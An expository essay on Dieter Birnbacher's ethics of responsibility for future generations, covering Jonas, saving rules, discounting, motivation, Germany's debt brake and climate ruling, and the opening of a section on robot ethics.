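# Dieter Birnbacher on responsibility for future generations and the ethics of robots

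## Birnbacher, Hans Jonas and what is owed to future generations

Dieter Birnbacher (born 1946) is a German moral philosopher who has written chiefly on medical ethics, the environment and duties to future generations. He held a chair at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf from 1996 to 2012. According to *Birnbacher, Dieter*, a profile by the Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung, a secular humanist foundation, he studied in Düsseldorf, Cambridge and Hamburg, wrote his first book on the later Wittgenstein and translated John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* into German. As an analytic philosopher, he first settles what a word such as "responsibility" means and what follows from using it. He is also a utilitarian in the tradition of Mill.

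Birnbacher spent much of his career giving public advice. In 2004 he joined the Central Ethics Commission at the German Medical Association, an independent body that publishes opinions on medical ethics, and he chaired it from 23 August 2013 to 30 September 2016 (Taupitz 2022, *25 Jahre Zentrale Ethikkommission*). He was later president of the DGHS, Germany's assisted-dying society. As president, he took part in the case in which the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a ban on organised help with suicide in 2020, according to the Humanistischer Pressedienst's *Vernunft und Verantwortung* (2026).

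Birnbacher's main work on the future is *Verantwortung für zukünftige Generationen* (1988), "Responsibility for Future Generations", which later appeared in French and Polish. It belongs to future ethics, the part of ethics concerned with what people now owe to people who will live later. He returned to the subject in a lecture in Warsaw on 8 October 2009, where he set out the main positions and some of his own.

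Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare, with each person's welfare counting equally. This applies regardless of when people live, so if emissions today ruin a farmer's harvest in two hundred years, that loss counts as much as the same loss next door next week. A utilitarian therefore needs no special principle to include future people in ethics. The difficulty is that there may be so many of them that their interests could outweigh those of people alive now.

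### Jonas's imperative

The German debate had a different starting point, Hans Jonas's *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (1979), published in English as *The Imperative of Responsibility*. Jonas (1903–1993), a pupil of Husserl and Heidegger, argued that older moral philosophy could confine itself to neighbours and contemporaries because human action did not reach much further, but that modern technology has changed this. In *Responsibility for Future Generations*, Birnbacher (2009) restates the argument as a claim that responsibility grows with both power and knowledge. People can now alter the distant future of humanity and nature, which once passed for fate. They can also foresee more of the danger, so they can no longer plead ignorance of harms they could have foreseen.

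From this Jonas drew a new imperative: act so that the effects of your action are compatible with the lasting existence of genuinely human life on earth. Humanity must continue to exist, and no generation has the right to gamble with that, whatever it might gain. Because people's power to act is still much greater than their power to predict, Jonas added a rule for choosing under uncertainty, which he called the "heuristics of fear". Under this rule, agents should avert possible harms before pursuing opportunities and, when in doubt, forgo a technical advance to keep the risk of disaster low.

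Birnbacher accepts the enlargement of responsibility. In *Filosofía de la historia y ética del futuro*, a critical survey of the field, Rohbeck (2010) describes the 1988 book as building on Jonas's view that technical power now puts human existence at stake and that ethics must therefore extend its time horizon. But Birnbacher seeks the solution in a complete balance of present and future interests rather than in an imperative. In such a balance, a gain weighs as much as an equal loss, so the heuristics of fear can survive only as a rule of thumb, which is sound only where the possible losses are far larger than the possible gains.

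In the lecture, Birnbacher therefore treats Jonas's rule as one outlook among others. He assigns it to a "pessimistic paradigm", in which later generations may well be worse off and the duty is to preserve what exists. In the "optimistic paradigm" of Condorcet, Kant and much of economics, later generations are expected to be better off, and the duty is to keep progress going. Thinkers seldom fit either type. Marx, for example, hoped that the growth of productive forces would free the workers, but he also wrote that capitalist farming robs the soil of its lasting fertility.

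### Anonymous people and the agents who can act

One objection to any ethics of responsibility for future generations is that it is too anonymous to bind anybody. Birnbacher takes this objection from Werner Becker, who held in 1989 that responsibility cannot be detached from its archetype, the special duties of roles in small groups. On this view, responsibility becomes vague when it is extended to "abstract, homogeneous individuals" whom nobody now alive can know.

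Birnbacher accepts Jonas's archetype but denies that it sets the limits of responsibility. People already accept duties towards those they cannot identify. An engineer must guard against a dam bursting even though no one can tell in advance whom the water would reach. If these statistical victims count, it is hard to see why people should not count because they are not yet born. Birnbacher holds that moral obligation exists partly to protect people whom personal loyalty does not reach. For the same reason, he rejects the view, which he finds in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, that we need to provide only for the next two generations, whose members we may meet. He extends responsibility as far as we can predict the effects of our actions. An extinct species or an exhausted mineral is gone for every later generation, so a decision to destroy it already concerns them all.

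This settles who may benefit from the duty but not who has it. Birnbacher concedes that it would be a conceptual mistake to hold constructs such as "mankind" or "the present generation" responsible, since they cannot act. He reads these terms as shorthand for the collective agents with the most influence, such as the governments and leading industrialists of the rich countries, and for the officials, lobbyists and academic advisers around them who prepare long-term decisions. He adds that ordinary citizens also have some influence, though they tend to overrate it.

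The translation makes it possible to assign the duty to particular agents, which Jonas's grander phrasing did not. It leaves a gap where many agents cause damage together, since each government can say with some truth that its own restraint would change little. Birnbacher partly answers this objection. His definition of responsibility requires only that an agent can influence an event, however indirectly and with whatever chance of success, so having little influence is no excuse. But the definition does not determine how much of the burden an agent with little influence should bear.

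### Wants and ideals

Birnbacher disagrees with Jonas most deeply about what should be preserved. Jonas held an ideal-regarding axiology, a theory of value on which some things, such as virtue or culture, are good whether or not anyone wants them. He wanted human preferences themselves to keep developing, or at least not to sink to a lower level. Birnbacher holds a want-regarding axiology, on which only satisfying the needs and preferences of beings is good, and he says he means this strictly. On this view, if we were certain that no future person would have any interest, direct or indirect, in a species now dying out, we would have no duty to save it, and perhaps no right to spend resources on it.

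His argument starts from what it means to hold someone responsible. People may set themselves any ideal they like, but when they demand that someone else carry a burden, they must offer reasons that person can understand and accept. Appeals to positive law, popular tradition or religious authority will not do for people outside their reach. Philosophers have always disagreed about virtue, dignity, justice, harmony and beauty. But Birnbacher claims that on every theory of value ever seriously proposed, what a subject finds satisfying in itself, consequences aside, is good to that extent. A duty that others can be expected to take up should therefore rest on this value.

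The claim about agreement is too strong. Kant opens the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* by saying that an impartial spectator could take no pleasure in the unbroken prosperity of a person without a good will, and he was certainly serious. Even if we grant the agreement, it shows only that everyone can recognise satisfaction as a value. It does not follow that there are no other values, or that other values can never support a demand. Birnbacher needs the further premise that a contested value may not impose burdens on those who contest it, which is a respectable liberal principle but is itself contested. People can also agree on a value without agreeing on a duty. Someone may think it good that people in the year 2500 should be content and still deny owing them anything.

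A follower of Jonas has a better reply than insisting on the ideals, which is that present people shape future wants as well as providing for them. A generation might use up the forests and raise its children to want only what a world without forests can provide. The children's modest preferences would then be fully satisfied. On a strict want-regarding view, nothing would have gone wrong, or at least nothing that the children's own satisfaction could reveal, and we cannot easily use a standard based on future wants to decide which wants to instil. Birnbacher can answer that people with richer wants usually get more satisfaction out of life, so the children have lost something. This will often be true, but it is a psychological claim and does not provide the guarantee Jonas wanted.

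Jonas's favourite example, the newborn child, supports his position less than one might expect. He thought that everyone can see an "ought" in the child's mere presence and helplessness, without needing a theory of value. But the child presents a need, and needs are what Birnbacher's axiology counts.

The ethicist Hanna Schudy (2012) raised the difficulty through a concrete case when she interviewed him in December 2011. She said that most people in Poland have no interest in protecting the Białowieża forest, one of the last remnants of the woodland that once covered the European plain, and asked whether it therefore deserves no special protection. Birnbacher replied that everyone who will live later must be counted too, because the destruction cannot be undone. His best guess was that these people will be richer than we are, will turn towards non-material goods, and will value natural things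 more as they become scarce. He also counts the attitude of those who ascribe intrinsic value to nature among the preferences whose satisfaction matters.

The forest is therefore safe if the forecast is right. Rohbeck objects that utilitarian future ethics assumes later generations will have unforeseeable technology but unchanged interests and needs, whereas he thinks scales of value will change most of all. The objection fails against this interview, because Birnbacher does expect wants to change. Part of it survives, however, because he expects them to change in the direction his conclusion requires, and he bases this on a general expectation about wealth and scarcity. The real advantage of Jonas's position is that it doesn't depend on any such expectation, though its weakness is that it offers little to persuade a Polish forester who does not share the ideal.

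### Whether humanity must continue

Views differ in the same way on whether humanity must survive. Günther Patzig, a German philosopher who published a book on ecological ethics in 1983, held that we must provide for the needs of future people who will exist anyway, but have no duty to ensure that any exist. He thought it would be regrettable if humanity became sterile, but not morally objectionable so long as nobody came to harm. At the other end, as Birnbacher reports, some Catholic moral theologians hold that humanity must reproduce even if conditions might rule out a life worth living.

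Total utilitarianism falls between them. It seeks the largest total welfare across all generations. Every life worth living adds to that total, so the continued existence of conscious life has high value as long as people find their lives worth living. The disappearance of conscious life would then be a moral disaster, even if it hurt no one. Average utilitarianism, which looks at welfare per head, is close to Patzig's position, because a population can shrink to nothing without making anyone worse off.

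In the lecture, Birnbacher explicitly endorses the want-regarding axiology ("Personally, I defend") but not the total view, and the question does not come up in the interview with Schudy. There is still good evidence that he holds the total view. Rohbeck cites the 1988 book for the project of establishing an intergenerational sum of benefits, in which living people represent the interests of distant ones. Anyone who adds up welfare in this way must count a missing generation of happy people as a loss. The lecture's sentence about moral disaster also has no "according to" attributing the view to someone else. So Birnbacher very probably agrees with Jonas that humanity ought to continue, but disagrees about the reason. For Jonas, the duty is towards the existence of genuine humanity as such, while for Birnbacher it lapses if life ceases to be worth living.

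Birnbacher's two commitments are in tension here. He excluded Jonas's ideals because a duty we can demand of others must rest on a value that everyone accepts. But far from everyone accepts that adding a happy person makes the world better. Mogensen, in *What does the future ask of us?*, sets out the opposing intuition as an "Axiological Asymmetry". If two outcomes differ only in that the first contains one additional person, the first is neither better nor worse if that person's life is worth living, and worse if it is not. Mogensen calls the intuition behind this widely held. Anyone who shares it will regard the total view's evaluation of extinction as another contested value judgment, and by Birnbacher's own test might refuse the burden.

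He could try to reach the conclusion another way. Koukouzelis, a philosopher at the University of Crete, argues that living people themselves have an interest in humanity's continuing, because some of what they value and do depends on there being people later. This interest is a want that exists now. But a duty founded on it would disappear if everybody ceased to care, and the hard case is a humanity that decides unanimously to end itself. For that case, Kaczmarek and Beard propose in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that extinction by choice would wrong our forebears, who gave life and limb for posterity, by making their sacrifices less worthwhile. This satisfies Patzig's requirement that an act must wrong someone in order to be wrong. A strict want-regarding theorist could adopt it only by allowing that the wishes of the dead still count.

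The total view also faces an objection from Jonas's side. Owen Clifton points out in a *Philosophical Quarterly* paper that a dystopia, if it is large enough, may contain a greater net sum of happiness than a utopia. The utilitarian then cannot explain why losing a utopian future would be terrible but losing a dystopian one would not. Clifton examines whether the value of rational activity could explain the difference better. Jonas would have recognised this kind of value, but it fails Birnbacher's test of acceptance for the same reason that dignity does.

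### How much each generation must save

Müller-Salo (2017) divides theories of future ethics into those that ask how to distribute goods among claimants living at different times and those that ask how present action can be justified to future people. The first kind includes rules of saving, which assume that there will be later generations and specify what each must leave to the next. The most modest rule is that a generation should pass on a stock of resources no smaller than the one it inherited. Birnbacher finds this rule in some uses of "sustainable development" since the United Nations' Brundtland Report of 1987. He traces its form to John Locke, who allowed people to appropriate land provided that "enough, and as good" remained for others.

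He thinks it politically hard to achieve and morally insufficient, mainly because it ignores population. For example, if 100 people share a stock of 100 units, each has 1 unit. If the next generation inherits the same 100 units but numbers 150, each member has 0.67, a third less, even though the rule has been kept. Gregory Kavka proposed in 1978 that resources should be equal per person across generations, rather than per generation. On Kavka's rule, the first generation must hand on 150 units, and if the third generation numbers 200, the second must hand on 200. No one can enlarge an oil deposit, so for such goods the rule can only mean leaving a substitute, such as machinery or knowledge.

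Birnbacher also objects that the minimal rule takes the starting level as given. Japan and the Netherlands do well on some scales of sustainability because they had little natural capital left to lose when the measuring began. He adds that the rule permits waste, since it does not require a small sacrifice now even if that would bring a large improvement later. Future chemists, for example, may regard it as a great folly that we burned mineral oil as fuel.

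He argues that a similar minimalism follows from Rawls's difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. Rawls designed the principle for members of one society. Suppose it is applied across time, with constant population, inexhaustible resources and technical progress that requires no saving. The earlier generation is then the worse off, so it need make no sacrifice for its successors. It may even leave them less than it received, because better technology will let them reach the same level of welfare with fewer resources. Every generation reasons this way, so all of them stay at the level of hunter-gatherers. Birnbacher had examined the problem in a 1977 article, and he notes that this consequence led Rawls to adopt different principles between generations. The argument counts against extending the difference principle mechanically across generations,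 but not against using it within a society.

Utilitarianism avoids stagnation but goes to the other extreme. It requires investment whenever the later gain in welfare exceeds the present loss. In a second illustration, with invented figures, 100 people hold 100 units, which they may use up or invest, and each invested unit grows into two for the 150 people who come next. A person's welfare is the square root of what he or she has, so every further unit adds less than the one before. Total welfare is greatest when the first generation invests 75 units. Its members then live on 0.25 units each and their successors on 1 each, and the sum of welfare is 200. An equal split would give everyone about 0.57 units and a sum of about 189, so utilitarianism requires the unequal outcome.

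In practice the demand would fall heavily on poor generations, such as those rebuilding after a war, because later people gain so much from what they save. If resources were inexhaustible, the richest generations could stop saving once further saving would add too little to their successors' welfare to justify the sacrifice. Critics call it unfair that the poor should go without for the sake of people who will be better off anyway. Birnbacher calls the unfairness undeniable, but replies that we do not automatically have a duty to bring about the best outcome. In his view, obligations stop at what can reasonably be asked, because earlier generations would otherwise not accept them. He adds that today's poorest countries cannot be required to save for the future, even though their next generation will be much larger.

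He adds that the objection is much weaker if later people will be worse off, since sacrifices then serve to prevent disasters. That is true, but in the interview with Schudy he predicted that material wellbeing would rise, and that is when maximising looks unfair. His position is easiest to defend for goods like the Białowieża forest, which even wealthy descendants could not buy back if we destroyed them. For ordinary capital, he has to rely on the limit of reasonableness.

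A utilitarian may not be entitled to that limit. Birnbacher included justice in his list of disputed values, so he can hardly use it here as an independent check on total welfare. He could argue instead that ethics makes norms for real agents, and that a moderate norm people follow produces more welfare than a strict one they ignore. This defence is consistent, but it has the awkward implication that a more selfish generation would owe less because it is less willing to accept sacrifices. To avoid this, he would have to distinguish what people cannot bear from what they merely prefer not to bear, and then ask how much of their unwillingness could be changed.

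## Why people neglect the distant future and what could change that

Economists express people's unwillingness to make sacrifices for later generations as a discount rate, which reduces the weight of future benefits and harms by a fixed percentage each year. Many economic models discount to match time preference, people's tendency to give a benefit or harm less weight because it lies in the future. Over long periods, even a modest rate removes almost all the weight of a benefit or harm. At 3 per cent a year, one death today weighs as much as about 369 deaths two hundred years from now.

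### Money, welfare and time preference

In his Warsaw lecture, Birnbacher allows discounting for money. If savings earn a real interest rate of 3 per cent, €100 put aside now grows to about €181 in twenty years, so €100 today is enough to cover a €181 bill due then. Without a real return, this discount is not justified. He also allows a discount for uncertainty, which usually increases with distance in time. Neither reason applies to welfare as such. Welfare does not earn interest, and a broken leg will hurt as much in 2226 as it does now.

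Birnbacher credits the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk with the best analysis of why people prefer to consume now. They may expect to be richer later, when an extra unit of a resource will add less to their welfare, or they may hope that using resources now will lead to technical progress. A utilitarian can accept both reasons, since they concern how much welfare a resource produces. The remaining reason is pure time preference, the preference for the present merely because it is present.

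The philosopher R. M. Hare thought that the logic of moral language ruled this preference out. Moral judgements are universalisable, which means that anyone who judges one case must judge all cases with the same relevant features in the same way, and Hare held that a date is not a relevant feature. Birnbacher replies that a rule can refer to relative distance in time. The rule "Every generation owes more to its children than to its grandchildren" mentions no particular date or person and binds all generations alike, so someone can hold it without contradiction. Birnbacher objects instead that the rule is biased. Anyone who makes a moral judgement claims that it is valid for everyone, and he thinks this claim is justified only if the judgement is made from an impartial standpoint. He cites Adam Smith's observation that a man would lie awake if he were to lose his little finger tomorrow, but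 would sleep soundly after the deaths of a million people he had never seen. Smith wanted an impartial observer to correct this perspective.

Birnbacher is right about Hare, but his own appeal to impartiality persuades only those who already think morality is impartial, whereas Hare's argument would have bound anyone who makes moral judgements. Birnbacher points out that communitarians, who tie moral norms to a particular group, also count the group's future members, but a group can do this and still give those members less weight. A better objection to the graded rule is that people are born every day, so there is no natural line at which a duty could drop. *Discounting* (2003) makes the related point that the composition of any generation is arbitrary, so there can be only one consistent theory of justice over time.

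Birnbacher (2003), in *Can discounting be justified?*, criticises discounting welfare in principle but cautiously defends it as a pragmatic option for a world of limited altruism. This is the same concession as his limit of reasonableness on saving. But a discount rate is a poor place for it, because once planners build the concession into a calculation, the 369 deaths look like a result of the analysis rather than an allowance for human weakness. *The capacity to solve problems as a rationale for intertemporal discounting* (2003), published in the same journal issue, contains a more selective proposal. Planners would discount "normal" problems, which a society's growing ability to solve problems should make less important, but not "vital" ones, which, on the best forecasts, will not shrink. This requires a forecast for each problem, which others can at least criticise.

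Birnbacher (2006), in *What motivates us to care for the (distant) future?*, attributes people's discounting of future welfare in their own decisions to a weakness of motivation. Someone who discounts a future loss knows how large it is but is less moved by it, unlike a mountaineer who underestimates how far he still has to climb to reach a hut. Birnbacher therefore thinks that the word "myopia" and the economist A. C. Pigou's phrase about a defective "telescopic faculty" are misleading. If he is right, discount rates taken from people's behaviour measure how weakly the future moves them, and economists cannot infer from those rates that people value the future less.

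Experiments support part of this account. Wade-Benzoni and Tost (2009), in *The Egoism and Altruism of Intergenerational Behavior*, review research in which a "generation" is any person or group that holds a role for a limited time and is then replaced by another. In one experiment, participants received $7 and decided how much to leave to a later participant. They left more when that person was due the same day than when the person was due in six months. Other experiments show that people's judgement suffers too. People thought it fair to leave less when they were giving than when they were receiving, and neutral advisers largely agreed with the receivers. Birnbacher can explain this finding because he holds that a strong motive for breaking a rule also makes people worse at noticing that it applies. But then the person who discounts the future does sometimes misjudge what is at stake, much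 as the mountaineer does.

### From accepting a rule to acting on it

Birnbacher calls the gap between accepting a moral rule and acting on it the motivation problem, and he distinguishes four steps from one to the other. A person must accept the rule as justified, adopt it as their own principle, apply it by recognising the situations it covers, and act. Someone may sincerely accept that we must not harm later people but never notice that the rule applies to their choice of car or heating. Philosophers dispute whether the first two steps are distinct. Internalists hold that accepting a moral rule already involves some motivation to follow it, while externalists think motivation is separate. Birnbacher leans towards internalism but thinks this motivation is usually too weak to overcome competing wishes.

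People readily say they value future generations, but they are slower to connect this concern with their own conduct. When Minteer and Manning surveyed residents of Vermont about environmental values, "future generations" was among the three values that respondents named most often and ranked highest. In a representative survey in Baden-Württemberg in 2001, 54% of respondents considered climate change a great or very great danger to society, but only 11% linked responsibility for it to their own conduct. Birnbacher connects such findings with the "low-cost hypothesis", according to which people follow environmental principles more readily the less they have to give up to do so.

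The survey is consistent with Birnbacher's account but does not prove it. A respondent whose emissions are a tiny share of the world's total may deny responsibility because he believes, correctly, that his conduct makes almost no difference. Birnbacher would answer that the respondent still has some influence. The 11% might therefore reflect a different view of responsibility as much as a failure to apply an accepted one.

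Birnbacher distinguishes three kinds of motive that can lead people to do what morality requires. Moral motives, such as conscience, make someone act because the act is a duty. Quasi-moral motives, such as love, compassion and solidarity, often lead to the same act without any thought of duty. Non-moral motives, such as the desire for recognition, lead to it only by accident. In everyday life the other two kinds support conscience, but they mostly fail to do so when the people affected live in the distant future. Compassion responds to identifiable people, which is why societies will spend heavily to rescue trapped miners even when the same money would save more lives through prevention. No one in the distant future is identifiable to us in this way. Self-interest gives little help either, because great-grandchildren who do not yet exist cannot protest, reward or punish. The prospect of posthumous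 fame may motivate a poet like Horace, but Birnbacher doubts that many people are moved by the thought of their descendants remembering them.

People also doubt whether their sacrifices will achieve anything. The forecasts may be wrong, or later people may find a remedy without help. Contemporaries may not join in, and one generation may go without timber to save a forest, only for a later one to cut it down. Motivation is unstable without what psychologists call a "control belief", the belief that one's action will bring about the desired result.

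Experiments partly contradict this. Wade-Benzoni and Tost report that uncertainty about how much successors would benefit had no effect on generosity as long as some benefit was guaranteed. When the successors might receive nothing, people became more generous. The proposed explanation is that complete power over others can awaken a sense of responsibility for them, much as Jonas thought a newborn child does. Future people are too helpless to punish us, and that helplessness may also be one reason we care about them. However, a single decision in a laboratory is much easier than two centuries of climate policy, in which people must keep making sacrifices for recipients they never see.

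### The chain of love

Birnbacher thinks the picture so far is too pessimistic because it omits indirect motivation, a motive aimed at something close at hand that also benefits the distant future. His main example comes from the Australian philosopher John Passmore, who described a "chain of love" in which each generation cares for its children and grandchildren and so benefits all later ones. Parents know and care more about what their children need than about what people in the year 2400 will need.

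Birnbacher's model makes the idea exact. A generation's compound welfare U(n) consists of its own welfare plus half the compound welfare of the next generation and a quarter of that of the one after:

U(n) = own welfare + 0.5 U(n+1) + 0.25 U(n+2)

Suppose there are six generations, and everyone can foresee a shortage, perhaps of energy, starting in generation 4. Generation 1 can either do nothing or give up one unit of its own welfare to develop a substitute.

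| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own welfare without investment | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Compound welfare without investment | 5.94 | 5.69 | 4.38 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Own welfare with investment | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Compound welfare with investment | 7.75 | 9.25 | 8.5 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

The calculation runs backwards from the last generation. Without investment, generation 6 has only its own 1 unit. Generation 5 has 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and generation 4 has 1 + 0.75 + 0.25 = 2. Generation 3 has 3 + 1 + 0.375, or about 4.38, and generation 2 has 3 + 2.19 + 0.5 = 5.69. Generation 1 has 2 + 2.84 + 1.09, or about 5.94. With the investment, generation 1 has 1 + 4.63 + 2.13, or about 7.75. It gains 1.81 by its sacrifice, although it sympathizes directly only with generations 2 and 3.

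The gain arises because generation 1 cares about generation 3, which in turn cares about generation 4, and so on. If we follow every link in this chain, a unit of own welfare in generation 4 counts for 0.375 units in generation 1's total, a unit in generation 5 for about 0.31 and a unit in generation 6 for 0.25. These falling weights amount to discounting, which Birnbacher can accept here because the model describes what motivates people, not what the welfare of later people is worth.

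The result depends on how strong the sympathy is, and Birnbacher works through only one pair of factors. The following calculation is not in his paper. If we halve the factors to 0.25 and 0.125, generation 1's total is 3.45 without the investment and 2.88 with it, so generation 1 would now refuse to give up one unit even though later generations would gain nine. Halving the factors also reduces the combined weight of generations 4 to 6 from 0.94 to 0.14, because the factors multiply along the chain. If the ratio between the factors stays the same, the two totals are equal at factors of about 0.35 and 0.17. The chain can therefore extend concern to distant generations, but only among people who care a great deal about their children's and grandchildren's lives.

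Birnbacher himself calls the model "hopelessly unrealistic" because it treats whole generations as single agents. Politicians, economic planners and heads of families make the decisions, and their power over later welfare differs enormously. Rich parents leave their wealth to children who would be comfortable anyway, and older people of modest means have little to leave. People are least able to invest against future shortages in the places where those shortages are likely to be worst. Love for one's own descendants may even work against the common future, since a family can protect its own children by buying them a house on higher ground.

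He also considers a version of the chain in which each generation learns generosity from the one before, so that only the first needs a motive of its own. In *A Golden Rule over Time*, Wade-Benzoni (2002) found in four studies that the behaviour of previous generations influences how people treat later ones. Participants who had been treated generously reported a need to return the generosity, and they did so by being generous to later generations. In later research reported by Medical Xpress (2018), knowing that predecessors had meant well affected decisions more than whether the outcome had been favourable.

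But people copy selfishness as readily as generosity, and the bias in judgements of fairness makes the copying unstable. Wade-Benzoni and Tost conclude that if each generation thinks it has left a fair share while its successors think they have received too little, the successors have an excuse to leave less in turn. Generosity may then decline from one generation to the next, even if nobody intends to be mean.

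### Goods, communities and meaning

Other indirect motives do not depend on having children. People who love a landscape or the music of Bach want it to outlast them, so they try to keep alive a tradition of valuing it. The American conservationist Aldo Leopold relied on this kind of motive. He thought concern for posterity was too weak to protect nature, so he proposed a "land ethic" that would teach people to love and respect nature for its own sake.

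Birnbacher's recommendation of this motive is odd given his want-regarding axiology, on which the forest matters only because beings want or need something from it. The motive works best in people who believe that the forest matters in itself. He can say without contradiction that a false belief about value may have good effects, but the practice of future ethics would then depend on the ideals he excluded from its foundations.

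Birnbacher concedes that such devotion may preserve the wrong things. He doubts whether future people will suffer from never seeing live members of species now dying out, and whether libraries of classical literature will be much use to people whose interests have changed. Meanwhile, we may be wasting something they will need badly. His doubt about species fits poorly with his later forecast, in the interview about the Białowieża forest, that people will value natural things more as those things become scarcer.

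Loyalty to a community can also make people care about the future. Someone who identifies as a German, a Christian or a scientist will care what becomes of the group, and may see their work as part of an enterprise that others will continue. Wade-Benzoni and Tost likewise report that people can feel connected to their successors without meeting them, so long as they regard them as members of the same group. Birnbacher calls such collective aims a mixed blessing and gives as examples imperialism, colonialism and world revolution, which all inspired sacrifices for a future that humanity would have been better without.

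Finally, people may want their lives to have meaning as part of something larger and longer-lasting. Birnbacher expects this motive to grow as religion declines and consumption ceases to satisfy. It is robust because people cannot be disappointed by results they will not live to see, such as whether distant descendants honour their effort. For the same reason it is open to abuse, as the history of Marxism shows.

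Later experiments suggest that Birnbacher underrated a related motive, the wish to leave a good legacy. In six experiments, Wade-Benzoni, Sondak and Galinsky (*Leaving a legacy*) found that people passing on burdens felt more guilt, cared more about their legacy and behaved more generously than people passing on benefits. Paek, Goya-Tocchetto and Wade-Benzoni (*The Andrew Carnegie Effect*) found that a simple reflection task could lead people to look beyond their families when allocating wealth. Governments might therefore do better to present nuclear waste or public debt as a burden we hand on than to present a clean environment as a gift, though it is unclear whether the effect outlasts the prompt.

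### Self-binding and its German test

Since none of these motives is reliable, Birnbacher adds self-binding, which means limiting one's later choices in advance to keep to a long-term aim. Ulysses did this when he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. Individuals can rely on conscience to bind themselves, but they cannot change their moral identity at will, and conscience gives way to temptation. Birnbacher therefore prefers an outside agency such as the state, which can also distribute the burden fairly and stop some citizens from free-riding on the idealism of others.

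Whole societies can bind themselves through education, laws and, more firmly, constitutions. Birnbacher counts representative democracy among the safeguards because it shields decisions from immediate popular pressure, though he doubts that representatives are less short-sighted than voters. Expert commissions can serve as a collective conscience, but politicians may ignore them for twenty or thirty years, and some warnings prove unfounded. Letting experts decide would usurp the people's sovereignty. International treaties and bodies such as the European Central Bank bind governments from outside. He also thinks governments should consider Edith Brown Weiss's proposal for a global court for future issues, which could expose harmful policies even without the power to impose sanctions. In the Warsaw lecture he added ombudsmen for future generations, lawsuits by associations on their behalf,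 and a commission like the UN's Human Rights Commission that could publicly denounce violations.

His two main constitutional examples come from the German Basic Law. Article 115, as it stood in 2006, limited new federal debt to the amount of public investment. Parliament replaced that rule in 2009 with the "debt brake". According to Thiele's expert statement to the Bundestag, the brake allowed the federal government structural borrowing of 0.35 per cent of national output without further conditions. The brake held for some years, and the Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations (SRzG) credits it with bringing the debt ratio back to an acceptable level in *Generationengerechte Staatsverschuldung und Investitionen* (2026).

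Parliament loosened the debt brake in March 2025. Dullien (2026), in *Reform der Schuldenbremse*, notes that the majority of the old Bundestag passed the change after a new one had been elected. The government may now borrow without limit for defence spending above 1 per cent of national output, and a special fund of €500 billion over twelve years pays for infrastructure and climate protection. The Stiftung Marktwirtschaft (2025), a market-liberal foundation, calculated that the government planned to increase federal debt of €1.7 trillion by half within four and a half years. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, warned in *Wie die Schuldenbremse weiterentwickelt werden könnte* (2025) that the rules no longer secure sound public finances in the longer term. An expert commission on further reform apparently could not agree, and three proposals were to go to the finance minister, according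 to n-tv's *Kommission zur Reform der Schuldenbremse kann sich offenbar nicht einigen* (2026).

The episode supports Birnbacher's claim that a constitution cannot guarantee its own survival. Unlike Ulysses, who could not untie himself, a parliament can undo its own restraints with a two-thirds majority. The change did not necessarily wrong later generations. They inherit railways and defences along with the debt, and a ceiling on borrowing protects them only if the government would otherwise have spent the money on itself. The old investment rule at least tied borrowing to its purpose. The environmental organisation WWF (2026) found that the future-oriented share of the federal budget had reached a record 23.1 per cent, but had risen by only 1.7 percentage points since the reform, a modest increase given the new room for borrowing.

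Article 20a, which commits the state to protecting the natural foundations of life in view of its responsibility for future generations, has had more effect than its general wording might suggest. In 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the Climate Change Act of 2019 was incompatible with fundamental rights because it lacked sufficient rules for cutting emissions from 2031 onwards (*Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful*, 2021). The judges found that the Act irreversibly shifted major burdens onto the period after 2030, according to extracts published by Clean Energy Wire. They also held that Article 20a obliges the state to protect the climate and aim for climate neutrality, as Germanwatch reports. The ruling is close to what Birnbacher hoped for, which was that an independent court would correct a short-sighted majority.

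The court, however, ruled on the rights of living people and did not act directly for the distant future. As the Ecologic Institute stresses, it examined only whether the Act violated fundamental rights, and it found that the Act violated the freedoms of the complainants, "some of whom are still very young". They were identifiable people who would be alive to bear the burden. A harm that begins in 2150 has no such complainant, so its victims would have to rely on the ombudsmen and lawsuits by associations that Birnbacher proposes.

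The judgment has not ended the conflict either. Kirchner (2026), in *Verfassungsklage gegen das schwarz-rote Heizungsgesetz*, reports that four young tenants and the association Deutsche Umwelthilfe have challenged a new buildings law because it would allow fossil-fuel heating for decades. On 30 November 2026, the environmental association BUND and other complainants from the 2021 case filed another complaint against three laws, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Klimaschützer klagen in Karlsruhe gegen schwarz-rote Politik* (2026).

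## Robots and self-driving cars: rights, agency and responsibility

In Birnbacher's want-regarding axiology, what matters is whether beings, human or not, get what they need or want. Animals count, and a machine would too if it had needs or wants of its own. In his undated talk *Ethik und Robotik*, Birnbacher turns to animal ethics to work out when a machine would count.

Birnbacher treats most ethical questions about robots as familiar ones, which ethicists of technology have long asked about reactors and cars. They concern robots as technical devices that people make, sell, use and scrap. Workers may lose skills once robots take over their tasks. A robot may be unsafe or hard to control, a harmless use may lead to a harmful one, and the public may reject the machines or dislike what they symbolise.

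The unfamiliar questions concern cyborgs (hybrids of human and machine), robots that can feel, and robots that act autonomously. In each case, Birnbacher starts with a conceptual question. To decide whether we may make cyborgs, we should first know whether a cyborg is a human being, a machine or something else. To decide whether a feeling machine has rights, we should first know whether anything that feels must be alive. And to decide whether an autonomous machine can be liable for damage, we should first know whether it has intentions and thoughts in more than a metaphorical sense.

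### Animals as the model

Animal ethics covers duties to protect people from animals as well as duties to protect animals. Some duties to protect animals are indirect. A visitor must not injure a farmer's cow, because it belongs to the farmer, and must not damage the farmer's milking robot for the same reason. A direct duty is one we have towards the cow itself, and the question is whether we could have such a duty towards a robot.

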